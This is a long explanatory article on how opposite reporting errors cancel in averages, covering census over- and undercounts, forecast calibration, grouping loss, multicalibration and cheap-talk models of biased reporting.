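# Opposite reporting errors in one population and what averages hide

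## What an average report can and cannot show

A reporting error is the gap between what someone reports and what is true. In many groups, some members report too high and others too low. If the two kinds of error are about equally large, they offset each other, and the group's average is close to the truth even though few individual reports are. This can happen in population counts, project forecasts, insurance quotes and medical risk scores. It is also relevant to the confidence levels AI models give with their answers and to what AI developers publish about the dangers of their models. People who receive many reports often see only a summary, usually an average.

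To check the 2020 U.S. census, the Census Bureau surveyed a separate sample of households and matched their answers to the census records. *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) reports that the national count was 0.24% too low, or about 782,000 people, a gap too small to tell from zero. That figure hides much larger errors in opposite directions. The count was 4.99% too low for Hispanic people and 3.30% too low for Black people, but 1.64% too high for non-Hispanic White people and 2.62% too high for Asian people. The Bureau also estimated 18.8 million omissions, or people the census did not count correctly, though some of them may have entered the total through statistical imputation.

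### The terms

Signed error is the report minus the truth, so it is positive when the report is too high and negative when it is too low. The Census Bureau follows the same convention, treating an overcount as positive. Absolute error is the size of the signed error without its direction. A manager who predicts ten weeks for a job that takes twelve has a signed error of minus two weeks and an absolute error of two weeks. Positive and negative signed errors offset each other in an average, which is called cancellation. The average signed error can therefore be zero even when each report is badly wrong, but the average absolute error would still be large.

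Over many reports, a person's errors have two parts. Bias is the person's average signed error, as when a software developer consistently estimates completion times a fifth too low. Noise is the scatter around that average, and it averages to zero. An extract from the book *Noise*, in Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021), describes software developers who estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days. Their two estimates differed by 71% on average. A constant bias cannot explain that difference, because it would affect both estimates equally.

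*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, draws the line between bias and noise in a different place. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman defines bias as the average error over many judgments and noise as the variability of error, whoever makes the judgments. A courthouse with one harsh judge and one lenient judge has a noise problem by that definition, which *Noise* calls "level noise". But the harshness is a bias when the harsh judge is considered alone, because it recurs from case to case and someone who knew its size could correct for it. The distinction matters in practice because noise in the narrow sense, the random variation in one person's reports, fades from that person's average as the reports accumulate, while opposite biases remain however many reports each person files. Those biases cancel only across people, and only if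 the group happens to contain the right mix.

Bias and noise can arise without intent, but shading means deliberately reporting above or below what one believes. People in the same line of work can shade in either direction. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), guidance from the staff of the US securities regulator, warns of managers who overstate or understate earnings by slightly less than the percentage that auditors tend to accept without question.

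A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong, since a project with an 80% chance of finishing on time will sometimes finish late. An observer can instead check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. This everyday definition is the third of four increasingly strict levels that Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) distinguish in *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk models. The fourth, which they call utopic, requires a correct risk for every possible combination of patient characteristics. The least strict, overall calibration (they say "mean calibration"), requires only that the average stated probability equal the overall frequency of the event, so forecasts can meet it even when nearly all of them are wrong.

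### One firm with two kinds of team

Suppose a firm runs 100 projects, each with its own team. Half the teams give themselves an 80% chance of finishing on time, and the other half give themselves 40%. In each half, 60% of the teams finish on time.

| | Teams stating 80% | Teams stating 40% | Whole firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Average stated chance | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Finished on time | 30 (60%) | 30 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
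| Average signed error, in points | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Average absolute error, in points | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall, but each is 20 points away from the rate at which similar teams finish.

Whether this hurts the firm depends on what it does with the forecasts. Suppose each late project costs $50,000 in penalties. The finance office averages the forecasts, expects 40 late projects and sets aside $2 million, which is exactly what the penalties come to. Suppose head office also sends a rescue crew to every project with a forecast below 50%. The crew goes to the 50 gloomy teams, 30 of which would have finished on time anyway, while the 20 late projects in the cheerful half get no help. The forecasts don't help head office find the late projects. It would have done as well, on average, by picking 50 projects at random, since the share of late projects is the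 same in both halves.

Real cases are usually milder. In *Interpretable machine learning for self-reported reduced uncorrected visual acuity in school students*, a model's predicted total nearly matched the number of pupils who reported poor eyesight, but its predictions were about 10% too high for primary schools and several percent too low for senior high schools.

### One shared quantity, or many separate ones

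Averaging can help when several reporters are describing the same thing. Sibony and Sunstein imagine ten analysts who forecast next year's sales at one company. If some forecast too high and others too low, their average will often be closer to the true figure than most of the individual forecasts. Sibony and Sunstein also describe a team of five shooters whose shots all miss the bullseye but land around it, so the center of the shots is close to it. This doesn't help the shooters, but the company can plan using the average instead of the individual forecasts.

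This is the reasoning behind Sibony's advice in the McKinsey Quarterly interview to collect judgments independently and then average them. Independence matters because people drift toward the boss's figure if the boss speaks first. The interview also gives an example in which averaging fails. Several people estimate how long a kitchen renovation will take, no two give the same answer, and all are too optimistic. Their average is too optimistic as well, because averaging removes the differences between people's errors but not the error they share.

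In other settings each reporter describes something different, as when every manager reports on one project or every clinic on its own patients. Cancellation then makes the total right but doesn't correct any individual report. The firm in the example could replace all its forecasts with the 60% average and be right about everyone only because both halves had the same true rate. If the cheerful teams had finished 70% of the time and the gloomy ones 50%, the average forecast would still have matched the overall outcome, but a 60% forecast for every project would have been 10 points off for each half.

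In Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, Kahneman recalls that executives at one insurer expected their underwriters' quotes to vary by about 10%, but the measured figure was 55%. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'* gives an example of such variation, in which one underwriter sets a premium of $9,500 and another sets it at $16,700. Kahneman counts both quotes as mistakes, even though they seem to balance out when averaged. He told Hidden Brain that "errors in both directions are costly," since the low quote gives up revenue or wins unprofitable business, and the high one drives the client to a competitor.

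If both underwriters priced the same client and the insurer charged the midpoint, $13,100, their disagreement would do much less harm. Ordinarily, though, each client sees only one underwriter and nobody takes the midpoint. Whether opposite errors help therefore depends more on the procedure than on the subject matter. Courts can also choose between one judge and several. A 2022 LSE review of *Noise* mentions assigning a bench of judges to one case, so that they all judge the same question. Otherwise, the reviewer notes, noise accumulates across decisions. The Marketplace extract cites a study of US asylum cases, assigned at random, in which one judge admitted 88% of applicants and another admitted 5%. Even if the court's overall admission rate were exactly what the law intends, that would not help a deserving applicant assigned to the second judge.

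### Decisions that need the total and decisions that need the cases

A finance office that can move money between departments during the year needs only an accurate total for its budget. If some departments overestimate their costs and others underestimate them, the errors may cancel out in the sum. If each department must stay within its own allocation, the office needs accurate figures for each one. A total is also enough for setting reserves against losses or forecasting overall demand, because these depend on the number of cases and very little on which cases they are.

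Decisions about whom to help, what to inspect or which project to stop, however, often depend on a threshold, and an error that moves a case across it changes what happens to that case. Van Calster and colleagues describe two models of heart-disease risk, with doctors selecting patients for intervention at a predicted risk of 20% or more. QRISK2-2011, which is well calibrated, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74. NICE Framingham would select 206 because it overestimates risk. A model that overestimated risk for half its patients and underestimated it for the other half would lead to overtreatment in the first group and undertreatment in the second.

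The general overestimate is visible in the average because the mean predicted risk exceeds the rate of disease, and adjusting the model's overall level may correct much of it. Opposite errors cancel out in the average, so they can be harder to find than a larger error that runs one way.

When a census is used to divide a fixed amount, an accurate total does not guarantee fair shares. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) makes this point about seats in the House of Representatives and federal funds that follow population. A census that missed 1–2% of people everywhere would get the national total wrong but leave each area's share about right. A census with a nearly perfect total but large opposite errors between groups could be less fair. The 2020 count was closer to the second kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight*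 (2022) reports statistically significant errors in 14 states, where the 2010 check had found none, even though the 2020 check was less precise. The National Academies also cite a simulation by the American Redistricting Project that corrected the counts for those 14 states. In the simulation, Minnesota and Rhode Island each lose a seat, Colorado fails to gain one, and Florida and Texas gain three each. Because the corrections rest on survey estimates with sizable uncertainty, the simulation is better evidence that opposite errors can move seats than of which seats moved.

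Some institutions have rules against letting errors offset each other. SEC staff tell companies and auditors to consider each misstatement separately as well as all of them together. The Journal of Accountancy (1999) quotes an example from the SEC staff's bulletin, in which a company that materially overstates its revenue misleads investors even if an equal overstatement elsewhere leaves its earnings correct. An investor who wants to know whether the business is growing needs an accurate revenue figure as well as a correct profit figure. SEC staff have since repeated the rule, according to Grant Thornton's *SEC staff issues statement on assessing materiality*.

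The US food-aid program SNAP follows the same principle. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service calculates each state's payment error rate by adding the overpayment and underpayment rates. Subtracting underpayments from overpayments would instead give the net cost to the taxpayer. USDA (2026) put the national error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%. For fiscal 2024, FOX 5 Atlanta's *SNAP* gives rates of 9.26% overpaid and 1.67% underpaid, which add up to 10.93%. Subtraction would have given 7.59%, still well above the 6% at which states now face penalties. Because the errors are mostly overpayments, the net figure would still have shown the problem, but it would have hidden the smaller group of households that received too little.

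### Overstating what?

The sign of an error depends on which quantity the reporter states. If a team puts its chance of finishing on time at 80% when the true figure is 60%, it also implies a 20% chance of being late when the true figure is 40%. Its signed error is plus 20 points for finishing on time and minus 20 for being late, though both come from the same opinion. We therefore can't tell whether a team that overstates a number is optimistic unless we know what the number measures.

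The point matters most when reports cover both progress and danger, because exaggerating the two serves different interests. A manager who wants to keep a project alive may overstate its progress, while one who wants more safety staff, or protection from blame if something goes wrong, may overstate its hazards. A company selling a product can have reason to overstate how well it works and understate how dangerous it is. If an analyst averaged that company's signed errors across the two questions, the result might be zero, and the company would look unbiased even though both errors favored its product. Before averaging, the analyst has to score both questions in the same direction, for instance by rating safety instead of danger, so that both errors are positive and don't cancel.

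## The arithmetic of errors that cancel

Once an analyst has scored every report in the same direction, a little algebra gives the amount of error that averaging removes.

### Averaging reports of one quantity

Suppose several people estimate the same number. Call the truth θ, the reports x₁ to xₙ and their average c. Each person's error has two parts, the gap between the truth and the average and the gap between the average and that person's report:

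xᵢ − θ = (c − θ) + (xᵢ − c)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (c − θ)² and (xᵢ − c)², plus a cross term, 2(c − θ)(xᵢ − c). Now average over all the reporters. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the cross term disappears, and rearranging the rest gives

(c − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the reports. Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem in *Making the Difference* (2007). It holds for any set of numbers, whether or not the reporters are honest or skilled.

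Suppose the true value is 100. Reports of 80 and 120 are each off by 20, so their average squared error is 400. Each is also 20 away from their average, so their spread, the average squared distance from that average, is 400 too. Subtracting the spread from the average squared error gives the squared error of the average, which is 400 − 400 = 0. Reports of 110 and 130 have squared errors of 100 and 900, or 500 on average. Each is only 10 away from their average of 120, so the spread is 100. The squared error of the average is then 500 − 100 = 400, because 120 is 20 too high.

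Page illustrates the theorem with seven published forecasts of the order in which football teams would pick the top twelve players in the 2005 NFL draft. Each forecaster's score was the sum of squared errors over the twelve players. The scores ran from 75 for the best forecaster to 235 for the worst, with an average of 137.3. Subtracting the spread of 102.9 gives the averaged forecast a score of 34.4, better than all seven. Page points out that the averaged forecast won't always beat every forecaster. The theorem only guarantees that it scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average.

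Page goes further and concludes that diversity matters just as much as individual ability, but the minus sign in the theorem doesn't justify that conclusion. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the theorem as a rearrangement of the bias-variance decomposition, a standard identity in statistics. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in it. If the reports of 110 and 130 in the example move apart to 100 and 140, the spread rises from 100 to 400, but the average squared error also rises, from 500 to 800, and the average report is still 20 too high. If every reporter is close to the truth, the average must be close as well, but a wide spread doesn't guarantee an accurate average.

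Someone who receives the reports can compute their spread but usually doesn't know the true value. Reports of 80 and 120 average 100, which is exactly right if the true value is 100 but 40 too low if it is 140, and the reports are the same in both cases.

To find out what adding more reporters would do, we need a version of the formula that looks ahead. Page gives one in a set of lecture slides:

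expected squared error of the average = B² + Var/n + ((n − 1)/n) × Cov

B is the average bias of the reporters, Var is the average variance of their individual errors, and Cov is the average covariance between one reporter's error and another's. Suppose the average bias is 10, the variance is 400 and the errors are independent, so the covariance is zero. One reporter has an expected squared error of 500. Averaging four reports lowers it to 200, and averaging a hundred lowers it to 104, but it can't fall below 100, the square of the bias. If the covariance is 100 because everyone has read the same newspaper, averaging a hundred reports lowers the expected squared error only to 203.

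Opposite biases do help here, because they bring B closer to zero.

The gains from a bigger crowd shrink quickly. Jack Soll, a decision researcher at Duke University, says in Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* that going from one person to two improves accuracy as much as going from 10 to 50. For squared error and independent reporters, the formula gives an even steeper decline, since adding a second person removes half of the one-person variance term and going from 10 to 50 removes only 8% of it.

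### Reports on both sides of the truth

Squared error gives large misses extra weight, which makes averaging look better. For the reports of 110 and 130, averaging cut the squared error from 500 to 400 even though both reports were too high. It did not reduce the absolute error, because the individual misses of 10 and 30 average 20, and the averaged report also misses by 20. The same is true of any two reports on the same side of the truth, because their errors don't offset each other.

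If the true value is 100, reports of 80 and 130 are off by 20 and 30, or 25 on average, but their midpoint of 105 is off by only 5. The midpoint's error is 20 less than the average error, and 20 is also the size of the smaller error. The same is true of any two reports on opposite sides of the truth, because the smaller error cancels an equal part of the larger one.

In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll use the term bracketing for when two judges' estimates fall on different sides of the truth. If this ever happens, averaging the estimates must give a lower mean absolute error than the average judge's. In three of their experiments, many people wrongly believed that the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than the average judge. Fewer people made this mistake when bracketing was frequent or easy to see. *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds*,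 a later review, adds that independent errors are more likely to bracket the truth, which is another form of the covariance term.

The average of two estimates can be closer to the truth than the judges are on average, but still further from it than the better judge. Suppose the true value is 100 and the judges estimate 95 and 125. The midpoint, 110, misses by 10, which is less than the judges' average miss of 15 but more than the first judge's miss of 5. A manager who already knew which judge was better should ignore the other one.

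### Many separate quantities

The same identity applies to signed errors when each reporter describes something different. The square of the average error equals the average squared error minus the variance of the errors. At the firm whose teams forecast an 80% or a 40% chance of finishing on time when the true rate was 60%, the errors were +20 and −20 percentage points. The square of their average is therefore 400 − 400 = 0, as it was for the reports of 80 and 120.

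That zero belongs only to the firm's total, but it is enough to pass the weakest check, overall calibration.

A stricter check is the reliability diagram, which *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) credits to Murphy and Winkler (1977). *Socrates Loss* (2026) describes the usual way to build one. The analyst divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, perhaps ten, and sorts the forecasts into them. Each bin becomes one point on a graph, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the forecasts in that bin were too high, and a point above it means they were too low. The firm fails this check because its 80% forecasts fall 20 percentage points below the diagonal and its 40% forecasts fall 20 percentage points above it.

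Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the diagram into one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

For the firm this is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. Taking the absolute value of each bin's error before adding them up prevents a bin that is too high from offsetting one that is too low.

Within a bin, however, errors can offset each other, because the analyst averages them before taking the absolute value. If the firm's analyst used a single bin from 0 to 1, the ECE would be |0.60 − 0.60| = 0, and the strict check would be the same as the weak one. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026), which uses bins with equal numbers of forecasts rather than equal widths, warns that ECE depends heavily on the binning. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret unless the binning is reported with it.

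ECE also discards the direction of the error. *V-ECE* (2026) recovers it by splitting the total into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, based on confidence in whichever outcome a forecast favors. At the firm, a team that gives itself a 40% chance of finishing on time is 60% confident that it will be late, but only 40% of such teams are late. It is therefore overconfident by 20 points, just like the cheerful teams, even though it underestimates its chance of finishing on time and they overestimate theirs.

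### Two groups that both say 70%

Suppose two equally large groups of people answer questions, and everyone claims a 70% chance of being right on every answer. One group is right 50% of the time and the other 90%. The average claim and the overall accuracy are both 70%, so the claims pass the test of overall calibration. The reliability diagram has a single point, at 70% on both axes, and the ECE is zero. Only group-wise calibration, the third and strictest check, reveals the errors. It uses a separate diagram for each group, which shows that the first group's claims are 20 points too high and the second group's are 20 points too low.

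We can put a price on this with the Brier score, the mean squared error of a probability. An answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the score is the average squared distance between that outcome and the stated probability. Lower is better. If someone states p and is right at a true rate of q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Anyone who knows only q faces an expected penalty of at least q(1 − q), and stating p instead of q adds (p − q)².

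| | Group right 50% | Group right 90% | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Signed error, in points | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Brier score as reported | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Brier score using each group's true rate | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The difference between 0.21 and 0.17 is 0.04, the square of the 20-point error. ECE does not detect it. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* explains that calibration errors are "improper" scores that ignore refinement, meaning how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. A forecaster who always states the overall average gets a perfect ECE without giving any information about individual cases.

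*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a similar case in a real AI model called Laya, whose pooled reliability diagram lies near the diagonal. The model was underconfident by 0.05 on decisions with three to five options and overconfident by 0.22 on those with eleven or more. The first group dominated the pooled average because it was larger, with 681 items. One remedy in the paper is to average the ECEs of the separate groups, so that a small group counts as much as a large one.

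Group errors don't always offset each other. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) measured the confidence of XGBoost, a common machine-learning method, on survey respondents grouped by ethnicity and education. The model was overconfident in every group, by 0.017 to 0.116. A pooled figure would still show the overconfidence, but not how much larger it was for college-educated Hispanic respondents, the group with the largest error.

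### Grouping loss

Statisticians call the 0.04 in the example grouping loss, which arises when cases with different true probabilities receive the same forecast. For the Brier score, it equals the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same forecast, averaged over all the forecasts. In the example, the true rates are 0.5 and 0.9, their mean is 0.7, and their variance is 0.2² = 0.04. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study this loss and give a medical example, in which a calibrated model assigns a 60% cancer risk to a group of patients. Some of them might belong to a subgroup where everyone has cancer, and the rest to one where only 20% do.

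The expected Brier score is the sum of calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Calibration loss is the squared gap between a stated probability and the average true rate of the cases that received it. Irreducible loss is what remains even for someone who knows every true probability. If we assume that every team really had a 60% chance, we can use this split to compare the firm's teams with the 70% groups.

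| | Teams stating 80% or 40% | Groups stating 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Calibration loss | 0.04 | 0 |
| Grouping loss | 0 | 0.04 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Each case has 0.04 of avoidable error, but the remedies differ. Recalibration, which replaces each stated figure with the frequency observed for it, would turn the firm's 80% and 40% into 60% and remove its avoidable error completely. It would not help the 70% groups, because 70% is already the observed frequency for that figure. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling, a very simple recalibration method, was often the most effective of those it compared. But any method that uses only the stated figure has to treat all the 70% answers alike.

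Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) divides forecast scores differently, into uncertainty, resolution and reliability. The 70% groups have an uncertainty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, no reliability error, and no resolution, because every forecast is the same. In this decomposition, the grouping loss is the resolution that the forecasters could have achieved but didn't. The total score is 0.21 with either method.

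Grouping loss is difficult to measure because we can observe only whether an event happened, not its true probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decision tree to divide cases with similar scores into regions. They draw the regions with one half of the data and measure each region's success rate with the other half. They also correct for random differences between small regions and real differences between forecasts in the same bin, both of which would exaggerate the result.

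This procedure yields a lower bound because it misses differences within a region. In the 70% example, a division that separated the groups perfectly would give the full 0.04. If each region were instead three-quarters one group and one-quarter the other, the regions' success rates would be 60% and 80%, and the estimate would be 0.01.

*Beyond calibration* tested 15 image-recognition models on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 pictures that includes paintings, toys and tattoos. Most of the models had substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration. ConvNeXt Tiny, for example, was well calibrated overall after recalibration but strongly overconfident on one part of the data and underconfident on another. The models had little or no grouping loss on the standard ImageNet photographs, and a text classifier likewise had grouping loss only on unfamiliar topics. Good calibration on familiar material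 is therefore weak evidence that errors aren't offsetting each other on new material.

How much the grouping loss matters depends on the decision. If an editor deciding which of the 70% answers to print loses $600 by printing a wrong answer and $400 by holding back a right one, printing is worthwhile when the chance of being right is at least 60%. The editor therefore prints them all. For the group that is right half the time, printing costs an average of $300 per answer and holding back would cost $200, so the editor loses an average of $100 per answer by printing. If the two costs were swapped, the threshold would fall to 40%. Printing everything would then be the right policy for both groups, and the grouping loss would cost the editor nothing, although it would still be 0.04.

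Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, describe calibration as "a control on averages" and prove bounds on this kind of harm. The potential harm is greatest when the calibrated probability is at the decision threshold, because any variation around it then puts some cases on the wrong side. In tests with six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets, their estimate of the harm explained about half of the variation in how much more decisions improved with advanced corrections than with recalibration alone. Standard measures, including ECE and the Brier score, explained at most a tenth.

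### Multicalibration

Group-wise calibration is easy to define for two groups, but in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) wanted a guarantee that covers a huge number of groups at once. Their motivating case is a lender that assigns everyone in a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a mortgage. This forecast is perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole, but it hurts the members who are well able to repay.

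Their answer is multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a chosen family. The groups can overlap, and the family can include every group that a certain kind of computation can pick out, such as all combinations of four recorded attributes. For each group and each stated value v, the average true probability of the members who received v must be within a small tolerance of v. The guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a minimum share of the population, and it allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group's members.

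The learning algorithm starts with a set of forecasts and searches for a group and a stated value where outcomes differ from the forecast by more than the tolerance. It adjusts those forecasts and repeats the search until it finds no more violations. With the 70% answers, it would find the group that is right half the time and move its forecasts toward 50%, then find the other group and move its forecasts toward 90%. These corrections reduce accuracy little, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated forecast can match the mean squared error of the best forecast in any comparison set to within six times the tolerance.

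Computing time is a bigger obstacle than data. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million doubles that factor. But the basic algorithm checks the groups one by one, so its running time grows in proportion to their number. Faster methods exist for families of groups with a convenient structure, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the general problem is as hard as a learning problem that researchers consider intractable.

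Multicalibration also can't protect a group that the recorded attributes don't identify. If nothing in the data distinguishes the 50% group from the 90% group, a forecast of 70% for everyone is fully multicalibrated, and the grouping-loss estimate is zero. Both concepts define the true probability relative to the available information, and on that information 70% is correct. The 0.04 counts as irreducible loss until someone records a variable that separates the groups, at which point it becomes grouping loss. If the variable is already in the data but nobody knows which one it is, someone has to search for it. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) notes that standard calibration analysis is limited when the right way to slice the data is unknown.

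### Whether a larger sample solves the problem

More data would not remove these errors, because a larger sample reduces noise and these errors are biases. It would make the pooled figures look more reassuring. With a million answers from the 70% groups, the overall accuracy would come out at 70% with a margin of about a tenth of a point. The reliability diagram would look even better, and the Brier score would still be 0.21.

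If the analyst knows the groups, the objection is mostly right, and the sample needn't be large. With 100 answers from each group, the standard errors are about 5 points for the group at 50% and 3 for the group at 90%. The 40-point difference would be unmistakable if the analyst looked at the groups separately.

More data is needed when there are many groups to check. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that keeping the ECE below a level ε in every group takes on the order of 1/ε³ observations, if the number of groups can grow as the target tightens. Plain calibration takes only 1/ε², since always forecasting the overall average achieves it. For a target of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is a million observations instead of ten thousand. The gap disappears when the number of groups is fixed, because the analyst can sort cases by the combination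 of groups they belong to and forecast the observed average for each combination, although ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations.

Dividing the data more finely also involves a trade-off, which *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) describes for decision trees. Cases in smaller groups are more alike, which lowers the grouping loss, but each group's average is based on fewer cases, which raises the calibration loss. In the paper's example, a tree that puts everyone in one group has a calibration loss of 0 and a grouping loss of 0.15. A tree with more splits lowers the grouping loss to 0.12 but raises the calibration loss to 0.29, so its forecasts are worse overall.

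An analyst who searches through many small groups will also find opposite biases that aren't there. Suppose everyone is right 70% of the time, and the analyst splits 2,000 answers into 100 groups of 20. By chance, about eight of the groups will score 50% or lower, or 90% or higher. These groups look just like the two in the example, but collecting fresh answers can distinguish real biases from chance results. Real biases will show up again, while the scores of lucky and unlucky groups will move back toward 70%. This is why *Beyond calibration* draws its regions on one half of the data and measures them on the other.

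At the extreme, each group contains a single case. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows that if no two cases are exactly alike, even a very large sample can't pin down the probability for an individual case without assumptions about how probabilities vary between cases. Each case supplies only one outcome, so the data would look the same whether every case had a 70% chance of success or 70% of cases were certain to succeed and the rest were certain to fail. If every case does have a 70% chance, Barber's formula implies that any valid 90% confidence interval must be at least 83 percentage points wide on average.

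Cases that repeat are an exception. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, show that the intervals can shrink toward zero if and only if the number of distinct types of case is smaller than the square of the sample size. The square appears because the number of pairs in a sample grows with the square of its size. A sample of 1,000 drawn evenly from 10,000 types contains about 50 matching pairs, even though most types never appear, and those pairs can be used to estimate how far a fitted model is typically off. A sample of 1,000 drawn from 100 million types would almost certainly contain no matching pairs.

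An analyst can also assume, as most statistical models do, that similar cases have similar probabilities. Similar cases then stand in for the missing repetitions of a single case, and more data narrows the estimate. But the estimate is unreliable if the assumption fails, as it does when two cases look alike in the records but belong to groups with opposite errors.

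## Why reporters in one organization lean in opposite directions

Groups with opposite errors can look alike in the records but face different incentives. Economists study such incentives with models of cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender can send without effort or penalty and the reader can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which an informed sender reports to a reader, who then makes a decision. The sender and the reader want somewhat different decisions.

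### Why reports become coarse

Suppose a branch manager knows next year's demand, while head office knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units. Head office decides how much stock to send and wants it to match demand. The manager wants 10 units more than that, to be safe. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the stock sent and the amount it wants. If head office believed every report, a manager who knew demand would be 50 would report 60. If head office subtracted 10 from every report, the manager would report 70, and the manager could offset any other fixed correction in the same way.

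A coarser report can still be credible. Suppose the manager says only "low" or "high," and head office takes "low" to mean 0 to 30 and "high" to mean 30 to 100. Head office ships the midpoint of the reported range, either 15 or 65 units. A manager with demand of exactly 30 wants 40 units, which is 25 away from either shipment. The manager prefers the small shipment when demand is below 30 and the large one when it is above 30, and so has no reason to misreport.

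Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender reveals only which range the truth falls in. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum* (2021) corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands. In the stock example, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1) times the manager's bias is less than 100. A bias of 1 unit allows up to seven ranges, and a bias of 10 allows up to two. A bias of 25 or more allows only one, so the report carries no information.

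The average shipment is 50 units, the same as average demand, despite the manager's bias. But the bias makes individual shipments less accurate. With the two-word report, head office's typical miss (the square root of its mean squared error) is about 18 units, compared with 29 if there were no report and zero if the report were honest.

Exaggeration is less harmful when senders are penalized for lying. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, describe a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which the penalty grows with the size of the lie. Everyone inflates, but readers who understand this can infer the truth, and only naive readers are deceived. The result holds only on a scale with no upper limit. On a percentage scale, inflated reports would bunch up near 100, where readers could no longer tell them apart.

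People in experiments also reveal more than cheap-talk theory predicts. In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) found that most truthful reports in the strategic part of their experiment were also the senders' best responses to their beliefs about the other players. Much of this honesty may therefore depend on those beliefs and could fade if senders expected different readers.

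### Consulting a second expert

Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) adds a second expert, whom the decision maker consults after the first. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they lean the same way, but it always helps if they lean in opposite directions, because each has a reason to contradict the other's exaggerations. The decision maker still can't learn the whole truth from a single round of reports, but sometimes can from a longer debate that allows rebuttal.

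Opposed experts can be useful even when one leans further than the other, so this benefit doesn't come from averaging. But the model assumes that both experts know the truth about the same question and that the decision maker knows which way each one leans. Managers who each report on their own project don't meet the first condition, since nobody else can contradict them.

If the experts report simultaneously, the decision maker can in theory get honest reports by penalizing disagreement. But Battaglini, cited by Blume and colleagues, showed that when the question has a single dimension, full honesty depends on the decision maker holding implausible beliefs after an unexpected report. Honesty is easier to get when the question has several dimensions. A sales director may want to exaggerate demand but have no stake in the production cost, while the factory manager may want to misstate the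 cost but have no stake in demand. The decision maker can then ask each about the subject on which they have no reason to lie. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a simple version and found that receivers learned more from two senders than from one.

Experts with opposing biases aren't always the best choice. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a principal who adopts one expert's proposal instead of combining their reports prefers experts with equal biases. Karakoç (2022) shows in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* that a second opinion may not be worth having if the decision maker doesn't know how biased two partially informed experts are.

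### Not knowing which way a sender leans

Readers often don't know a sender's direction. Suppose true values vary around a mean of 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Each sender adds 10 or subtracts 10 with equal chance, regardless of the truth. Across many senders the average report is right. A single report, however, has a variance of 200, half of it from real differences and half from shading. The best linear estimate therefore moves only part of the way from the mean toward the report:

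100/(100 + 100) = 1/2

After a report of 120, the reader should estimate 110. The rule behind this estimate has a mean squared error of 50. Taking every report at face value gives a mean squared error of 100, which is no better than always guessing the mean. If the true values follow a normal distribution, the best formula, which isn't linear, only lowers the error to about 45.

A reader who knows which way a sender shades can recover the truth exactly. In this example, the reader could learn this by comparing one past report with the outcome. But the example assumes that senders shade by a fixed amount whatever the reader does. Real senders may change their reports once they know the reader has found them out.

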